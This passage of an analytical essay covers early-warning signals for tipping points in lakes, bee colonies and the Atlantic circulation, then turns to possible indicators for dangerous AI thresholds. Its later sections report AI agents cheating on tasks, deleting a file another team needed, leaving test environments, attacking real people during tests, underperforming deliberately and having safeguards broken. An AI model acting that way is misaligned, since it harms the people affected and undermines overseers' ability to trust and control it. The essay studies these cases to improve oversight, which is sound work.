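At the start, small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 12 bass in summer 2008 and 30 more in summer 2009. The bass produced about 1,300 young in 2009. The small fish began to crowd together as their numbers fell, probably for safety. By mid-August 2010 the lake resembled its neighbour, where bass had dominated all along.

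The team sampled both lakes daily for three summers, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In July 2009 the chlorophyll in the altered lake almost stopped recovering from small disturbances. Its autocorrelation rose close to 1, and its variance stayed high for most of that year. The neighbouring lake showed no sign of an outside shock, such as unusual weather, that could explain this. The warning came more than a year before the transition was complete.

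A manager might have had much less than a year to save the old food web. Carpenter and colleagues measured the time to the end of the transition, not to the point where removing the bass would no longer have helped, and they didn't test whether anyone could have reversed the change. They also say they created ideal conditions, with a slow driver, frequent measurements and a second lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter adds that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. With only one comparison lake, nobody could estimate a false alarm rate.

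### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers can't test warning signals by experimenting on the climate, so they have often tested them on records of past collapses. If variance rose before nine out of ten collapses, rising variance seems to have a detection rate of 90%. But records of collapses don't show how often variance also rises in systems that don't collapse. If it rises in nine out of ten of those too, it doesn't help predict which systems will collapse.

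Testing the signals only on systems that collapsed can also make the detection rate look better than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population under constant conditions, so the threshold never came closer. In 266 runs the population collapsed anyway, by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population has to move in the same direction several times in a row to reach the threshold by chance, and in the data those moves can look like slower recovery.

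Boettiger and Hastings point out that when the warning came, each of these populations was still more likely to recover than to collapse, so the cases shouldn't count as successes even though the populations did collapse. They compare the mistake of counting them to one made in criminal trials. A prosecutor may show that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, but in a large city several innocent people may match it, so a match doesn't make guilt nearly certain.

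### The price of catching most collapses

Counting a smaller rise in a signal as an alarm catches more of the dangerous cases but also produces more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this tradeoff for three records: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an Antarctic ice core that covers the start of a past glaciation.

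For each record, they fitted one model of a stable system and another of a system approaching a threshold. They ran each model 500 times and counted how often rising variance would have raised an alarm. They also tested a method that fits both models to the data and raises an alarm if the second fits much better.

| Record | Measurements | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: model comparison | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: model comparison |
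|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

On the ice core record, variance had a detection rate no higher than its false alarm rate, so it did no better than an alarm that sounded at random. Researchers had cited the same record as an example of early warning. Comparing the models worked perfectly on this record, but much less well on the two shorter ones.

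Even these results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because all the test data came from the two models it was choosing between. A real system may not behave like either model.

### What an alarm means when danger is rare

The meaning of an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous cases are. Suppose 5% of lakes of a certain kind are about to tip, and a signal has a detection rate of 90%. Out of 1,000 such lakes, 50 are about to tip, and the signal sounds for 45 of them.

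If the false alarm rate is 50%, roughly the rate for variance in the simulated population, the signal also sounds for 475 of the 950 safe lakes. Only 45 of the 520 alarms are then correct, so a lake with an alarm has a 9% chance of being in danger. If the false alarm rate is 5%, there are about 48 false alarms, and the chance is 49%. At the 81% rate for the water fleas, an alarm would raise the probability of danger from 5% to only 5.5%.

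A signal with many false alarms can still be useful, because the absence of an alarm is also informative. At a false alarm rate of 50%, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 1%. For the laboratory that stood to gain 1 or lose 20, an instant test with these error rates would be worth about 0.38 at a 5% prior, even though more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 5% would raise that value to about 0.80.

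### Nine lakes with long records

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on plankton records they collected from nine lakes around the world, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. To avoid the error of looking only at collapses, they included 242 series that did not lead up to a critical transition as well as 44 that did. A critical transition is a tipping event of the kind that slower recovery should precede. The series covered 9 to 30 years.

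Most signals did no better than chance. The most successful approach combined several plankton groups and recalculated the signal as each new measurement arrived. It had a 59% chance of classifying a monthly series correctly and a 71% chance for a yearly one, but both margins of error included 50%. The traditional approach, which follows one group through a moving window of time, had only a 29% chance on yearly data. O'Brien and colleagues had also favored every method by choosing the data preparation that worked best on the lakes that tipped.

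Overall accuracy can mislead when most systems are safe. Always predicting "no transition" would have been right for 85% of the 286 series without detecting a single transition. Looking at missed transitions and false alarms separately is therefore more useful, especially for EWSNet, a machine-learning model. On monthly data, one version detected 92% of the transitions but raised false alarms in 80% of the other series. A version trained on rescaled data detected only 12% and raised false alarms in 23%, so it raised alarms at a higher rate for series without a transition than for series with one.

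O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the more sensitive version could be useful if missing a transition is worse than intervening unnecessarily, but its usefulness is limited. With a base rate of 5%, an alarm would raise the probability of danger to only 5.7%, while no alarm would lower it to about 2%. Some managers could find that reduction useful, but the method would raise false alarms for four out of every five safe lakes.

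O'Brien and colleagues looked at plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of these 18 communities met their criteria for a critical transition. Several others changed abruptly in ways that the theory doesn't cover, perhaps because conditions themselves had changed suddenly. The researchers counted these among the 242 series without a critical transition, so the signals performed badly even though the test tried to include only the kind of transition the theory covers. They admit that their classification is a best guess from the available data, and mislabelling some lakes could have lowered the scores.

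### Ten bee colonies and three requirements

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three requirements that are easy to confuse:

- The signal must be dynamically plausible, meaning that the system can undergo the kind of transition that the signal should precede.
- It must be detectable in data that people can actually collect, with all their gaps, noise and seasonal changes.
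- It must be useful for prediction. It should distinguish systems that will tip from those that won't, early enough to help, and tell people more than ordinary observations do.

Early-warning signals could plausibly work for honeybee colonies. In standard models, a colony shrinks as the death rate of its foragers rises, and it dies out when that rate reaches a critical value. The colony recovers more slowly from disturbances as the rate approaches that value.

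Early-warning signals of collapse are hard to detect in honeybee colonies. When Proverbio and colleagues simulated a year of colony data, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. With a far longer record, the signal became significant after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, but a colony infested with mites can collapse within one or two years.

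One test of whether the signals could predict a collapse used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table shows how well each signal separated the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Daily averages | Measurements every 20 minutes |
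|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. Checking whether a hive was getting colder worked better than either, though still not well. The exact scores are unreliable, because there were only ten hives and the scores differ greatly between the two columns.

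Even the mean temperature helped little. Proverbio and colleagues set the alarm level to best balance detection against false alarms. In the daily data, the alarm eventually sounded in three of the five colonies that collapsed and in all five that survived. Healthy hives also cool down in autumn, which probably explains many of these false alarms. Proverbio and colleagues still think an imperfect warning a month ahead could help beekeepers if it leads them to take preventive action. That seems reasonable when the precaution is as cheap as treating a hive for mites.

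### Putting a date on an Atlantic collapse

The stakes are much higher for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. It helps keep western Europe mild, and it could collapse if enough fresh water entered the North Atlantic, for example from melting ice.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the circulation might collapse. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they instead used sea-surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020. They found that variance and autocorrelation had been above their earlier range since about 1970. They then fitted a model of a system moving steadily towards a threshold and calculated when the system would reach it.

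*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) reports their original estimate as 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. They later disclosed two coding errors through a data archive, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), and published an *Author Correction* (2025). The corrected estimate is 2065, with an interval from 2037 to 2109.

That interval is too narrow because it assumes that the correction for general warming is right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the rise in global average temperature from the regional temperature. When they subtracted it only once, the estimated date moved to 2123 and the interval to 2075–2288. They prefer the factor of two because it best matches more direct estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004, which is a good reason to favour the earlier date.

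The usable warning period may also be short. At the estimated rate of change, a 50-year record can show a reliable rise in variance only from roughly 60 to 20 years before the threshold. Earlier than that, the rise is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, and later, the circulation could easily tip by chance before anyone had collected enough data.

Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainty is too large to predict a date. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) cites them in arguing against extrapolating these signals to a tipping time, but it treats the signals as a reason for concern and argues that the threshold may be approaching faster than climate models suggest. Morr and eight co-authors (2026) revisit the 2023 estimate and conclude that extrapolating from historical data can't reliably date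 a collapse, which doesn't show that a collapse is far away.

Estimates based on other data give different dates. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* uses the saltiness of the water near the southern edge of the Atlantic and estimates that the collapse will happen around 2050, with a 59% chance that it happens before 2050. Its interval for the date, 2037 to 2064, is narrower than the Ditlevsens' partly because it covers only 80% of the probability.

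Simulations suggest that a reliable warning would need far more data than anyone has. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before the circulation collapsed in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In different simulations, *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) found that the standard signals had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. Runs that ended in collapse looked much like the others until shortly before the collapse.

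Better statistics may improve detection of an approaching threshold more than predictions of when it will be crossed. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) checks whether variance is rising along a straight line or along the accelerating curve expected near a threshold. In his first test, on a simple simulated system, the method gave a warning before the threshold in all 100 runs. But the estimated location of the threshold varied a lot, and the earliest warnings placed it much too close. The method used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 levels of the driver, far more than most of the lake records contain.

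Some researchers have instead looked for physical signs of an approaching collapse. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). They found that the amount of fresh water it carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before the collapse, while the usual statistical signals varied with the period analysed. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) used a more detailed ocean simulation and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward shift of the Gulf Stream since 1993.

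These signals are easier to interpret than a rise in variance, but they depend on the simulated circulation collapsing for the same reason the real one would. Both simulations added fresh water to the Atlantic. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 61 experts held in June 2026, warns that warming caused by carbon dioxide may weaken the circulation through a different process, so experiments with added fresh water are probably not enough to predict its future.

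The participants broadly agreed that the Atlantic circulation will weaken as the climate warms. They also broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, and were particularly worried about false alarms. They disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened since about 1850, whether North Atlantic temperatures reliably track it, and whether realistic warming could make it tip. So the Atlantic signals have not clearly met any of the three requirements that Proverbio and colleagues describe.

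Climate models haven't resolved the question either. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, none of the models in the latest major assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the panel had less confidence in that finding than before. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen think such models overstate the circulation's stability. There may also be no fixed temperature at which it tips. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), a repost of a Utrecht University release, says the outcome could depend on how fast the Earth warms. If so, the threshold is partly a rate of warming, as for the ball in the sliding valley, and measuring the temperature alone could miss the danger.

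## Which measurements could reveal an AI threshold

AI laboratories collect far more data than anyone has on a lake or a beehive, but nobody knows which measurements would change before a threshold. As with the beehives, a warning signal has to be plausible, detectable and useful for prediction.

### Whether critical slowing down carries over

Detecting critical slowing down requires a stable state, a slow driver and a long record of regular measurements. AI capability has no stable state because it keeps growing, and the variance of a growing quantity can rise whether or not there is a threshold ahead.

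The people who check AI systems are a more promising place to look. Suppose AI agents write a company's code and its staff review every change. As long as the staff can review more than the agents write, the backlog shrinks back to normal after a busy week. Let ρ be the incoming work as a share of what the staff can handle. In the simplest model of a queue, the average backlog is

L = ρ / (1 − ρ)

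The backlog L averages 1 change when ρ is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. It also takes longer to recover from a busy week as ρ rises. L + 1 equals 1/(1 − ρ), which is the reactor formula with ρ in place of k. The company could plot 1/(L + 1) every month and extend the line to zero to estimate when the agents will write more than people can check. That point is close to the self-improvement threshold, beyond which faults pass into the next generation of AI before anyone finds them.

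This signal would be easy to spoil. Staff who fall behind may start to skim, or the company may let one AI system review another's work. The backlog then stays short while more faults get through. The idea is also untested, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

Another problem is how fast the driver, AI capability, changes. One estimate of variance needs about 40 observations, which would take about nine months if a company counted serious faults once a week. At the current pace, the length of task that AI can complete grows about sixfold in that time. Daily counts would take about 40 days, and task length would grow by only about 29%, so a daily backlog might be usable where a weekly fault count is not. Each new model also changes the system itself, so the records would have to start again.

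### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures an AI system's capability by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person needs, not how long the AI works. An agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI six times on each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use this version as their baseline:

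log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the AI's chance of success, α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024.

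METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is possible because METR had no valid timings for 29% of its earlier set of 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would move the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

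Nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous. At the current pace, AI will reach a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, in under ten months and a horizon of one working year in nearly two years.

The required success rate is just as uncertain. Suppose β is 0.7 and the horizon is 27 hours. On the same curve, the AI would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 17 minutes, and 10% of the time on tasks of about 238 hours, or six working weeks. A company that wanted AI to run its research unsupervised might need a success rate near 99%, while an attacker who could try again after every failure might need only 10%. Both rates are far from 50%, the point on the curve that METR estimates best.

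An average also hides a lot of variation. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, so the rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours. Successive doublings of the horizon could therefore bring gains in ability of very different sizes.

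AI also does better on tasks with checkable answers than on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as marginally above its bar on this kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

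A factor of 33 amounts to about 18 months at the current pace, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. This is a good argument against using METR's chart to predict when research will be fully automated. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can pick tasks whose success is easy to check, such as breaking into a computer.

METR has a fairly good measurement of how fast AI capabilities are growing (the rising inflow in the lake example), but it has not measured the level at which they would cause a catastrophe (the most inflow the lake can absorb).

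### How strongly AI speeds up its own development

The self-improvement threshold comes closest to having a number like the reactor's k. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Suppose that 1% more capability adds a% to labour, 1% more labour adds b% to effort, and 1% more effort, counting all the effort so far, adds c% to capability. If computing power stays fixed, capability, A, grows at a yearly rate proportional to

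A^(ab − 1/c)

Progress therefore accelerates by itself if a × b × c is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The critical value of k is also 1.

The number c is the return to research effort, or how many times capability doubles when the total effort so far doubles. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the return to software research, with a median of 1.2. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published estimates in 2024 for fields such as computer chess and computer vision, some above 1 and some below. The table shows what Davidson and Houlden's range means if a and b are both 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

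| Return to research effort | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | More than 4,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | About 6 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | Under 8 months |

More computing power would keep progress going in the slow cases, and the return could fall as the easy discoveries run out. Even so, the estimates range from a runaway within a year to a near standstill.

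A reactor operator can work out k from the neutron count while k is still below 1. The nearest equivalent for AI is how much faster a laboratory advances with AI's help, which METR examined at Anthropic using internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's result that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

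In a reactor, a count twice as high as the source alone would give puts k at 0.5, and the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.67. The formula behind these figures doesn't work for an AI laboratory because it describes a count that has settled under a steady source, and Anthropic's models, staff and computing power all keep growing.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, instead uses the doubled speed to estimate the extra labour behind it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Growth in training runs also contributes to progress and hasn't sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings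 her estimate to a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

This calculation is sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, if software is improving 2.5 times as fast, labour must have increased about 6-fold. The required increase is 21-fold if labour has a weight of 30%, and 3.7-fold if it has a weight of 70%.

Davidson takes the Anthropic result as strong evidence about the parameter *a*, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in research labour. The result also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, though the shortage could still hold research back later. He thinks self-sustaining acceleration may or may not happen. Even without it, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

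Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

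The two companies may really differ, or their indexes may measure different things. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on another test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for it.

METR also tried a more direct measurement in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One task can't represent all of AI research, but if laboratories repeated such trials with each new model, they would get a series of comparable readings of a, much like an operator's readings after each movement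 of the control rod.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The readings also arrive late. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. That is a delay of sixteen weeks, and the time horizon now doubles in about that time.

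### How often agents break the rules

Some measurements bear more directly on whether people can keep control. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs.

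Cheating may go with worse behaviour. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

A model that rarely cheats can still be close to the threshold. Astra cheats least, yet it is among the most capable models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the cheating rate stays constant. If the rate halves while companies run twice as many agents and each successful attempt does ten times as much harm, the expected harm rises tenfold.

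Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the test and on how carefully people look for cheating. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases, and NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar warning about its own counts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites audits that found cheating in 0.3% of one set of test logs and 3.4% of the successful runs in another. Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and tasks, but a hundredfold range makes it hard to choose a cheating rate that should trigger an alarm.

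The number of trials limits how rare a failure a test can detect. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p is above about 3/n. A laboratory that sees no failures in 475 runs can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.6%. To rule out a rate of one in a million, it needs about three million trials without a failure. At that rate, a company whose agents do ten million tasks a day would average ten failures a day.

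Repeats of the same task are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than runs on different tasks. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. An agent that never cheats in 25 scenarios could still cheat in about 11% of situations, however often researchers repeat each scenario.

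In 2025 the AI researcher Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to get beyond the 3/n limit. They estimate the chance that each test query produces a bad response, even when that chance is tiny, and look at how the highest chance grows as they add queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million (10⁸) chance of producing the response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million (10⁶) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of a million queries will have a chance of about 1 in 340.

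Jones and his colleagues found that forecasts of rare behaviour could work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is probably the best available method for catching such behaviour before a wide release. It assumes that later queries will resemble the test queries, which may not hold if attackers look for weak points or agents get new powers.

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards are relevant to the misuse threshold. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke through Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 95% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. Getting past the safeguards may not give an attacker anything useful, so people would also have to test how much the answers help a novice.

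### What near misses show

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident began as a test of this kind, during which agents left a controlled environment to look for the answers. Another followed in Britain, where OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes the agents' actions online as unauthorised.

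A near miss shows that one route to disaster is at least partly open. To judge how close the disaster was, researchers need to know what would have stopped the agents next. Suppose 1% of runs include an attempt to leave the test environment, 1% of those attempts succeed and 1% of the successes do lasting damage. Then one run in a million does lasting damage, and researchers could track each percentage separately long before a disaster happened. Multiplying the percentages underestimates the risk if an agent that gets past one barrier is more likely to get past the next.

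Incident counts are hard to compare over time without knowing how much people used the systems. If incidents double in a year while agent runs quadruple, the number of incidents per run has halved, though total harm may still have grown. Better monitoring can also raise the count by finding incidents that people would previously have missed.

The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence than their presence. By the same arithmetic as before, two years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 1.5 catastrophes a year, even if AI systems had stayed the same. They haven't, so most of the record without catastrophes comes from weaker systems. Some near misses also leave no trace, and a company may not disclose those it notices.

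### Whether abilities appear suddenly

None of these measurements gives much warning if a dangerous ability appears all at once. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones had. On some tests, such as arithmetic problems, scores stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply.

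In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a model has to get 20 symbols right in a row to score a point. If it gets each symbol right 80% of the time, it scores about 1%. At 90% it scores 12%, at 95% it scores 36%, and at 99% it scores 82%. A smooth improvement at each symbol can therefore appear as a jump in the score.

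The jumps can still be dangerous under this explanation, because a real cyberattack may also need all 20 steps to succeed. But the explanation is useful because researchers can measure success at each step and anticipate a jump. Scoring doesn't explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks rose above chance only after a model's prediction error during training fell below a particular level, even when they used smoother scores.

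In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to forecast such jumps. They gave smaller models extra training on a task and found that the jump then came earlier. From how the jump moved as they added training, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability. Epoch AI estimated that year that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the method would have given at most about a year's warning. Better software would shorten that. The method also works only if someone has already thought of the ability and built a test for it.

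Experienced forecasters have misjudged even smooth trends. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By that March, she already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### How tests mislead

The 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test set contained few tasks long enough for the model to fail. A model that passes almost every task could be slightly or far above the test's upper limit. Researchers can still set a lower bound on its ability, but a regulator who wants to rule out danger needs an upper bound.

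Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's set. Having two specialists attempt every task would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting task design. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, models could outgrow the new tasks within a year.

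Tests can also understate what a model can do. An agent may fail because it has poor tools or too little computing power or time. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their own systems with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. If that is even roughly right, a test run with an outsider's computing power is a poor guide to what the company can do with the same model. The companies also have stronger unreleased models, so public results may lag behind the level that matters for self-improvement.

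Cheating inflates test results. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the attempts on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this awareness and on deliberate underperformance.

The lead times in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has yet seen any of these indicators precede an AI catastrophe.

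| Indicator | What it measures | Threshold it bears on | Likely lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review backlog | Whether people can check AI's work as fast as AI produces it | Self-improvement | Months, if reviewers keep up their standards | Hasty or automated reviews hide the problem |
| Time horizon | Length of checkable task that AI completes half the time | Self-improvement and misuse | Months to about two years | Nobody knows which horizon is dangerous |
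| Research speed-up and returns | How strongly AI accelerates its own development | Self-improvement | Months at most, and possibly none | Estimates fall on both sides of the critical value, and companies keep the best data secret |
| Cheating rate | How often agents break rules during tests | Loss of human control | Unknown | It can fall while the possible harm grows |
| Forecasts of rare behaviour | How likely the worst response is across many more queries | Misuse and loss of human control | Weeks or months before a wide release | Real use may differ from the test queries |
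| Safeguard break rate | How often one attempt gets past a model's safeguards | Misuse | Little, once the model is public | A break may or may not give useful help |
| Near misses | How far an actual failure got | Loss of human control | Anything from days to years | People may not notice or report them, and a quiet record proves little |
| Success at each step | Progress towards a task that needs every step to go right | Misuse and self-improvement | Under a year | Somebody has to think of the dangerous task first |

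## Turning a measurement into a decision to slow down

Several of the AI indicators would give only a few months' warning, and much of that time would pass before any response took effect. Someone has to notice the warning and confirm it isn't a false alarm. Then a company or a government has to decide to slow down, carry out the decision, and wait for it to change what AI systems can do. A warning comes early enough only if its lead time is longer than all of these steps combined.

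### Where to put the trigger

Suppose the measured quantity doubles every D months and the whole reaction takes R months. Between the warning and the moment the slowdown takes effect, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(R/D). If L is the feared level, restraint has to begin no later than at

trigger = L / 2^(R/D)

AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much they would grow if the reaction took a year. The length of each step is an informed guess. Anthropic plans to publish its risk reports every three to six months, and METR's review of the company's July models took sixteen weeks.

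| Step | Months | Total growth by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| A routine test shows that a model has passed the trigger | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Outside evaluators confirm the result | 3 | 3.2 times |
| The company or government decides what to do | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Laboratories wind down the work | 1 | 6.9 times |
| The slowdown takes effect, as models already trained come into use | 2 | 10 times |

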